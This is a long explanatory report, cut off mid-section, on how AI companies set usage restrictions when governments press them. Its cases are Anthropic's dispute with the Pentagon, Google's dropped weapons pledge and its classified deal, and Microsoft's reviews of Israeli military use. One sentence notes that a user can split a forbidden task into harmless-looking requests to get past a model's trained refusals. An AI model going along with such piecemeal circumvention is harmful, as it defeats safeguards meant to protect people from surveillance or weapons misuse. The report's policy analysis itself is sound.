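# How AI companies decide on usage restrictions when governments press them

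## Usage restrictions, who sets them and how governments can respond

A usage restriction is a limit that the maker of an AI model sets on what customers may do with the model. Most restrictions target fraud, malware and similar misuse, and few customers object to them. Governments are unusual customers because they use models for intelligence analysis, military planning and law enforcement, and because they hold legal powers over their suppliers. They sometimes ask a company to drop a limit that interferes with their work.

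The sharpest clash came in early 2026 between Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have faced similar problems. In each case, much depends on where the restriction is placed and what the law would allow without it.

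### Where a restriction can sit

The most visible place where a company sets restrictions is its usage policy, the rules it publishes for all customers. The company writes the policy alone, can change it at any time and enforces it by suspending accounts. The policy is weak against a government because agencies buy on their own terms. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, brought into force a standard contract clause for buying large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service or policies of the contractor.

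Companies therefore write the limits they care most about into a negotiated contract, which can loosen or tighten the usage policy. Anthropic loosened its own policy this way in 2024, with exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. If the government breaches a contract term, the company can object, stop work or go to court, but it first has to learn of the breach. The terms are also often secret. In an interview for *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), held on the day the Pentagon's deadline to Anthropic ran out, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the public was arguing over a contract no one had seen.

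Developers can also build a restriction into the model itself by training it to decline certain requests. The restriction is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so it works even on a network with no outside connection and no employee watching. It works less well when context determines whether a request is acceptable. A request to match two lists of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people at a protest in Ohio, and a user can split a forbidden task into requests that look harmless. Training can also block legitimate work, so companies sometimes relax it. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in 2025, it advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material.

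The way a model is deployed also limits its use, though more crudely. A model offered only through the cloud runs on a data center's servers, and users need a connection to reach it, so it is poorly suited to a missile or drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its signals. Someone could still use the cloud model to pick targets and then send the list to a weapon somewhere else. Some contracts place company engineers with security clearances alongside the users. These engineers may see misuse that nobody at headquarters could, although secrecy rules restrict whom they can tell. A company that hands over the weights for the customer to run on its own machines gives up most of this control. Intermediaries may also stand between the company that wrote the restrictions and the people using the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recounts that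 Claude reached US defense and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud.

Companies enforce the policy and the contract through monitoring. On an ordinary commercial service, a company can scan prompts with automated filters and review the logs of a suspicious account. On a classified network, the prompts and answers stay inside, only people with clearance can read them, and the agency controls who gets the logs. Duffy doubted that Anthropic could police a surveillance ban even outside such networks. She suggested that Claude might end up in license plate readers or the systems of commercial data brokers, and that it was hard to see how the company would trace what happened to the output.

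Once a model runs on a classified network, only the limits that come from its training or the hardware hold without the customer's cooperation. The usage policy and the contract are still legally binding, but in practice they depend on the agency complying, or on an employee with a security clearance noticing a problem and having a way to report it.

To governments, the same arrangements look like a loss of command. Wei and Shu, who argue for state control, say a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority by writing refusals into the model, changing the model in an update, or threatening to withdraw it. The military may be unable to reconstruct why a model declined a request at a critical moment. They add that officers gradually adjust their habits to whatever the dominant model will do. They propose treating every commercial model as a replaceable part and keeping the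 rules, logs and final approval in a layer that the state owns. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how easily a military could swap one leading model for another.

In June 2026, President Trump addressed the threat of withdrawal with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It tells agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* called this the memorandum's most striking provision, since it means a company cannot pull a deployed model on its own. An update that made a model refuse more requests would also need approval. Because the memorandum instructs agencies, a company will usually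 encounter the requirement as a term in its next contract.

Civilian buyers, at least, want to know when a supplier removes a limit. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's clause gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

### What "any lawful use" means

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Officials also call it "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained the reasoning in a January 2026 speech, which Hendrix quotes. He said the Pentagon would judge models on accuracy and relevance, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications."

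There is a serious case for a contract term that lets a government use an AI model for any lawful purpose. Elected legislators and courts make the law, and officials are accountable for breaking it, while a private supplier is accountable to neither voters nor the chain of command. On this view, a company that bans specific uses is adding its own rules to the law. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool they have planned around will work.

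On paper, a contract term that permits any lawful use and a ban on a named use both rule out a use that is plainly illegal. They differ in three situations. If no law addresses the use, only the ban prohibits it. If the law is disputed, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what counts as lawful under the term, and the supplier may never learn that the question came up. Under a ban, the supplier can object without having to prove that the use is illegal. If the law changes, what the term permits changes with it, while a ban stays the same until both sides agree to amend the contract.

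GSA nearly made a version of the term standard for its suppliers. Its March 2026 draft clause gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies. The refusal provision mattered as much as the license because it would have affected how models were trained, not just what contracts allowed. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry objected and GSA dropped both provisions in June. The June draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

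How much the word "lawful" matters depends on the subject. The restrictions in Anthropic's contract concern two areas where US law leaves a great deal open.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The US military has no rule requiring a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though many people assume it does. The governing document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Shortly before the revision, the CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revised version kept the basic structure of the old one.

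The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the directive's requirements. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Those who authorize or operate a weapon must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

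Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the weapons fall into certain exempt categories. The exemptions are mostly defensive. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists among them operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base, where a human could not react fast enough, and systems that use non-lethal force against equipment.

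Critics have focused on the review and the word "appropriate". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. One defense of the vagueness is that a missile interceptor, which has seconds to act, needs a different kind of human control from a drone hunting for one vehicle in a city. Duffy made a similar point to Hendrix, that where human judgment belongs depends on the technology and the conflict.

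Suppose the Pentagon wants to put a language model into a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets. If the reviewers approve and the drone can comply with the law of war, "any lawful use" covers it, but Anthropic's ban would still prohibit it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, the other expert Hendrix interviewed, doubted that such a drone could comply, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm. He may be right about current systems, but the Pentagon's lawyers and reviewers would make that judgment, and the answer could change as the systems improve.

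The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. NSPM-11 orders an update, which Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says could change the American approach "radically". A contract that ties a supplier's limits to current policy therefore gives less protection than one that states the limits explicitly.

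According to Toh, Congress already requires the Pentagon to report to lawmakers when it waives its safeguards on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law, require that operators can intervene in or shut down a system, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

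### Commercially bought data on Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private affairs. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people lose much of that protection for information they hand to a business such as a bank or phone company. The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police need a warrant to make a phone company turn over an extended record of a customer's movements.

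*Carpenter* concerned data that the government compels companies to hand over, and agencies have read it as not covering data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency, a part of the Pentagon, took that position in a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, which confirmed that it bought phone location data (memo linked in Brennan Center for Justice, 2026). The main privacy statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, restricts what phone and internet providers may give the government, but it contains little about data brokers, companies that gather records from apps and advertisers and sell them. An agency can therefore buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand, which slides published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) call the "data broker loophole."

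FBI Director Kash Patel told senators under oath in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information, and said the practice is consistent with the Constitution and the privacy statute (FedScoop, 2026). Customs and Border Protection bought domestic flight records, including passengers' names and itineraries, from a data broker owned by major airlines, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). It is unclear how much federal agencies spend in total. The California slides put the figure at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, but the documented amount is far smaller. In 2021, the Center for Democracy and Technology found 30 contract awards worth about $86 million altogether.

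Opponents find the distinction between taking and buying absurd. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* includes a comparison by Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who likens the purchases to police without a warrant paying your landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. Defenders reply that any advertiser or foreign government can buy the same records, and that it would be odd to bar only the American government from the market. The House passed a bill to close the loophole in 2024, but it did not become law. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* lists several successors in the current Congress.

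AI makes this issue more important because it removes a practical limit on what agencies can do with the data they buy. An agency could always buy a billion location records, but it needed analysts to make sense of them. A language model can help join those records to browsing histories and financial data and pick out patterns about individuals, at a small cost per person. Duffy said that agencies could do this "within a purely lawful framework." But Toh considered mass analysis of Americans' data to be at odds with the Fourth Amendment, though he conceded that the Supreme Court and Congress had not directly dealt with it. Under "any lawful use", an agency could go ahead while the question remains open.

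Duffy reasonably questioned whether the restriction concerned the Pentagon, since domestic surveillance falls outside the department's traditional role. It seemed to her to belong in a contract with the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA). Toh replied that the NSA is part of the Pentagon, that data brokers do not separate Americans' records from foreigners', and that intercepts of foreign targets also collect Americans' communications. These points make the restriction relevant to a Pentagon contract, but they are not evidence that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for domestic surveillance.

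### Who decides inside a company

Policy and legal staff usually draft the usage policy and contract language, with advice from engineers on what a model can reliably do. Executives negotiate with the customer and decide what to concede. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the executives. It can step in when a matter threatens the whole business, but it seldom argues over individual clauses. Disputes that become public tend to reach senior leaders quickly. In February 2026, for example, Hegseth set the deadline for Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave its refusal.

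Corporate law affects how much freedom the people who set usage restrictions have. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects.

Under the business judgment rule, US courts do not second-guess directors' decisions if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The rule applies to ordinary companies too, so a board can usually rely on it whether it turns down a military contract or signs one.

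### What a government can do

A government that dislikes a restriction can simply buy elsewhere. The US government also has stronger means:

- Ending a contract: agencies can generally cancel for their own convenience, and NSPM-11 tells them to drop companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to administration policy, as Crowell & Moring report.
- Exclusion from supply: a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a product endangers national security systems, lets the Pentagon keep it out of its own and its contractors' systems.
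- Compulsion: the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work, and officials threatened Anthropic with it.
- Export controls: the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals.
- Standard procurement clauses: an agency can write its terms into every contract at once, as GSA did, and reserve the right to suspend use of a model at any time.

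## Google and its weapons pledge, made in 2018 and dropped in 2025

Google had a dispute over military AI in 2018, eight years before Anthropic did, but at Google the demand for a restriction came from employees. They won a public promise that the company would not build AI for weapons. Executives removed the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

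### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that applies AI to military imagery. In 2017 the Pentagon's analysts had more drone video than they could watch, and it wanted software to detect and classify objects in the footage and flag images for human review. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, on terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed.

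The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) shows why the sales team wanted the work. Aileen Black, who sold to the military for Google, called the competition a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and a colleague said Amazon was one of the bidders. Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept read the larger figure as Google's future revenue, though Black's wording could also mean the whole program's budget. Black also linked Maven to a contract worth up to $10 billion, under which the Pentagon was preparing to move much of its computing to the cloud. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed.

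In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about how the press would treat a story about Google and AI weapons. Black answered that the news would leak anyway and that Google would do better to announce it first. Google kept quiet, and reporters broke the story in March 2018.

By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Dozens of senior engineers were among them. Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but the signatories wrote that their involvement "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because of Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its direct reach into billions of people's lives (Common Dreams, 2018).

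Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million, and the company described the work as "non-offensive". Leaked emails later undercut her claim about the contract's size. The Intercept counted about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number in the dozens.

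On June 1, Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. According to attendees cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the contract while it was actively seeking military work. Google Cloud refused to cancel early because it said it honored its contracts, but it promised to take no follow-on work. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Claude later ran inside the Maven system.

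### The AI Principles

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles over Pichai's name. They set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
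- Surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said that it would not have bid for Maven under these principles, the NZ Herald reported, but their wording alone does not settle whether they rule it out. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage may help someone choose a target, but its main purpose could equally be described as saving analysts' time, and Google Cloud said at the time that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, with some justification, because Google would decide what counted as a weapon's main purpose and which surveillance norms were internationally accepted.

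The pledge allowed Google to keep working with the military. Pichai listed cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as work that would continue, and the cloud division still wanted Pentagon business. Google also warned in the principles that its list of banned applications "may evolve" as its experience grew (Google, 2018, policy archive copy).

Even so, Google withdrew from the competition for the $10 billion cloud contract in October 2018. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

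DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had made stricter promises. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 the laboratory also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the 2026 agreement, recounts both promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. His two accounts of the 2026 agreement are detailed but come from one side.

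### The ethics council and the return to defense work

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would advise on hard cases under the principles but could not block a project. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions. Google's own reviewers and executives continued to interpret the bans.

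Google's defense work grew while the bans were still in force. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of several suppliers for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The Next Web lists that contract among the steps between Maven and the classified agreement. Google also became less patient with protest. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the company fired employees who had demonstrated against its Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, and that Pichai told the remaining staff "This is a business" in a memo.

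### What executives changed in February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI principles. The new version has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and does not list applications that Google will not pursue. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google now promised human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

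Hassabis, by then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had published frameworks companies could use as common standards. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security."

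Google's post announced an update but did not tell readers that the company had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office complained that the post came no closer to disclosing the change than a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner calls irreconcilable with the deletion. Hassabis is partly right, because under both the 2018 and 2025 texts Google goes ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed risks. But in 2018 Google ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the benefits, and since 2025 it has considered them case by case. Google adds in the post that it will take into account whether a customer needs custom development or can use "general purpose, widely-available technology", a distinction that became important a year later.

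The blog post mentions no vote by the board or shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other shareholders could hardly have stopped the change, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through special shares that carry ten votes each.

### Gemini on the Pentagon's networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that ran on Gemini. Three months later Google added AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for the department's workforce of three million. Both services ran on unclassified systems.

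At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a vice president, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, TechSpot reported. Hassabis told the same meeting that he was comfortable with this and that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Google and the Pentagon signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing contract worth up to $200 million and gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to them. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

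The contract is classified, so most of what the public knows about its terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no veto over how the government uses the models, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

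Lawyers who studied the reported wording of Google's contract thought it weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon appeared to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's had none. He also read the clause on safety settings as requiring Google to remove a safeguard if it blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). These comparisons are provisional because outsiders have seen only parts of each contract.

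The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon that passes the Pentagon's review would presumably satisfy both. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run inside a drone. The researcher was more concerned about the precedent, since later and more capable models could go to the Pentagon on the same terms.

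In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* notes that the withdrawal became public on the day of the classified agreement. Google's reviewers could still refuse a project when they knew what it was for. Under the classified agreement they no longer know, as Turner (2026) points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google cannot weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if the customer doesn't have to disclose it.

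### How employees and management responded in 2026

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, Time reported that August. A new campaign began in late February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had personally signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could disregard a hundred resignations from ordinary engineers but would find it hard to lose Dean. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner then met him for lunch, bringing a 25-page plan for contract terms and a review body. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it. Hassabis later referred the plan to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Meanwhile, by Turner's account, senior managers kept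 assuring him that the leadership would not sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses.

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. The staff argued that Google would lose the ability to monitor how the Pentagon used its models, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). Turner learned of the agreement from a group chat close to midnight and says Google never announced it internally.

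Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to staff the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments and would continue to, but he did not confirm that the contract existed (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Google said publicly that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). The 2018 letter had rejected this appeal to what other companies were doing.

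The letter gathered about a thousand signatures within a week, well short of the 2018 total even though the workforce was much larger. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in London voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition for two unions. Only existing union members voted, while recognition would cover about 1,000 people (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union members asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

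Several people left Google over the following months, but the Pentagon agreement stayed in place. Turner left on June 9, and a Google director quit over the contracts the same week, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, though no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reports it alongside delayed models and the loss of several top researchers to rivals. In October Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned over the company's American and Israeli military contracts. She said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In November, *The Google Whistleblower Taking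 on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that her campaign after resigning had helped make Google reverse course on gagging former staff.

That protest achieved less than the one in 2018 partly because layoffs and cost-cutting have made tech workers easier to replace, or at least more afraid of being replaced. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also learned from that episode and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2018 protest was also against one small contract that Google could let lapse, whereas by 2026 the Pentagon was among the customers for Google's main AI product.

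### Commercial rivalry or a new view of national security

Google's executives said the 2025 change was a response to the world situation, while many critics attributed it to money. The dates help somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

Google wanted defense business before it made the pledge. The 2017 emails show a sales team pursuing Maven partly to get ahead in cloud computing, and the 2018 principles still allowed most defense work. Google won its share of the 2022 cloud contract while the bans were still in place, so the desire for Pentagon revenue cannot by itself explain why Google dropped them in 2025.

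By 2025, the product had changed. When Google sold image recognition for a single program, its reviewers could look at the purpose and decide. A company that offers one general-purpose model to an entire defense department cannot know in advance what people will do with it. It can write the ban into the contract and risk losing the customer, or it can drop the ban. Competitors had also loosened their restrictions. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic made exceptions for intelligence agencies later that year.

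The national security explanation fits Google's published reasons but doesn't easily explain the timing. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and concern about Chinese AI was widespread well before 2025, yet Google kept the bans. Fortune (2025) noted that Google removed them about two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is only weak evidence against the national security explanation, because executives may have needed time to change their minds.

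The examples Google's leaders gave do not explain well why it dropped the pledge, because the old principles already allowed that work. Cybersecurity, which Hassabis defended in January 2026, was on Pichai's 2018 list of permitted military work, and nothing in the principles stopped Google from helping to defend against dangerous pathogens. The 2025 post did not name any weapon or surveillance system that Google now believed democracies needed from it. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is more consistent with wanting to sell general-purpose access while avoiding building weapons to order than with a change of mind about weapons.

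Pressure from the Pentagon, which began after Google dropped its bans in 2025, also contributed to the 2026 agreement. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and in the following weeks it punished Anthropic for refusing. Turner had warned managers that Google was vulnerable because it held many government contracts and faced monopoly cases brought by the Justice Department. Google could have lost far more by refusing than the contract was worth.

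Commercial rivalry, which intensified with the move to general-purpose models, therefore explains the 2025 reversal better than a new view of national security does. Both could have contributed, since an executive can sincerely believe an argument that also helps sales. Internal documents could still change this judgment, as the leaked emails changed the understanding of Maven.

### A pledge that executives could revise alone

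The pledge lasted more than six and a half years. It kept Google out of further Maven work and contributed to the company's withdrawal from a very large contract. But the executives it restrained also interpreted it, and they could delete it without notifying customers or employees or getting anyone else's agreement.

DeepMind's 2014 promise was supposedly firmer because, by Hassabis's account, it was a term of the sale. The founders who had sold the company, including Hassabis, were best placed to enforce such a term. By the time Google put Gemini, which DeepMind builds, on military networks, Hassabis was a senior Google executive and had co-written the post announcing the new principles.

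Turner's plan was meant to make this kind of quiet reversal harder. A seven-member review body, with two members from the cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have recorded this. To dissolve the body, they would have had to give advance notice and disclose any outstanding findings that Google was breaking its own rules. The plan would not have stopped a determined chief executive, but employees would have known what was happening while they could still object.

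Hassabis has argued against relying on such structures. He once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. He later concluded that a governance board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and that he could achieve more by being trusted and taking part in decisions. The 2019 council, which collapsed in nine days, is some evidence for his view. Turner replies that someone involved in the decisions faces the same crisis with less transparency and with shares in the company, and that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limit in the classified agreement. On the reported terms of the contract, Turner is right about the result, though nobody outside Google can tell what it would have signed without Hassabis.

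Companies need a way to revise their rules. A ban written in 2018 with drone footage in mind might wrongly exclude, for example, software that helps intercept missiles aimed at a city. Google could have announced and explained an exception for such software and kept the rest of the ban.

Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped Maven after employees protested, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. They worried that even if Google accepted their terms, it might back out again.

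## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to the Israeli government

In 2021 Israel's government bought cloud storage and software from Google and Amazon under a contract called Project Nimbus. Israeli officials thought employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to cut off the service, so they wrote terms to prevent a cutoff. Microsoft sold similar services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, but on the standard terms it offers all customers. In September 2025 Microsoft relied on those terms to switch off some of the services the ministry was using.

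### Microsoft's first review

Early in 2025, the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft's technology during its offensive in Gaza. Several employees then interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and accused the company of harming civilians (Combs, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*, 2025). Microsoft ran an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts.

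Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, and no breach of its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on cloud services it bought from other companies, so the reviews covered neither.

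In the same statement, Microsoft disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It judged requests individually, approving some and denying others.

Shareholders who wanted more scrutiny of Microsoft's military customers criticized the review in a briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. The company had not published the full report or said which employees the reviewers spoke to, so outsiders could not tell how much the finding relied on staff assurances.

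### The phone recordings and the second review

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Microsoft's Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) quoted a description of the scale as "a million calls an hour".

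The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft replied that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit intended to store.

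Nine days after the story, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. The company said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

The review drew on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this type of investigation. But a cloud provider bills for storage and AI services, so it knows roughly how much a customer uses and where. Its engineers and sales staff also write to each other about what the customer wants.

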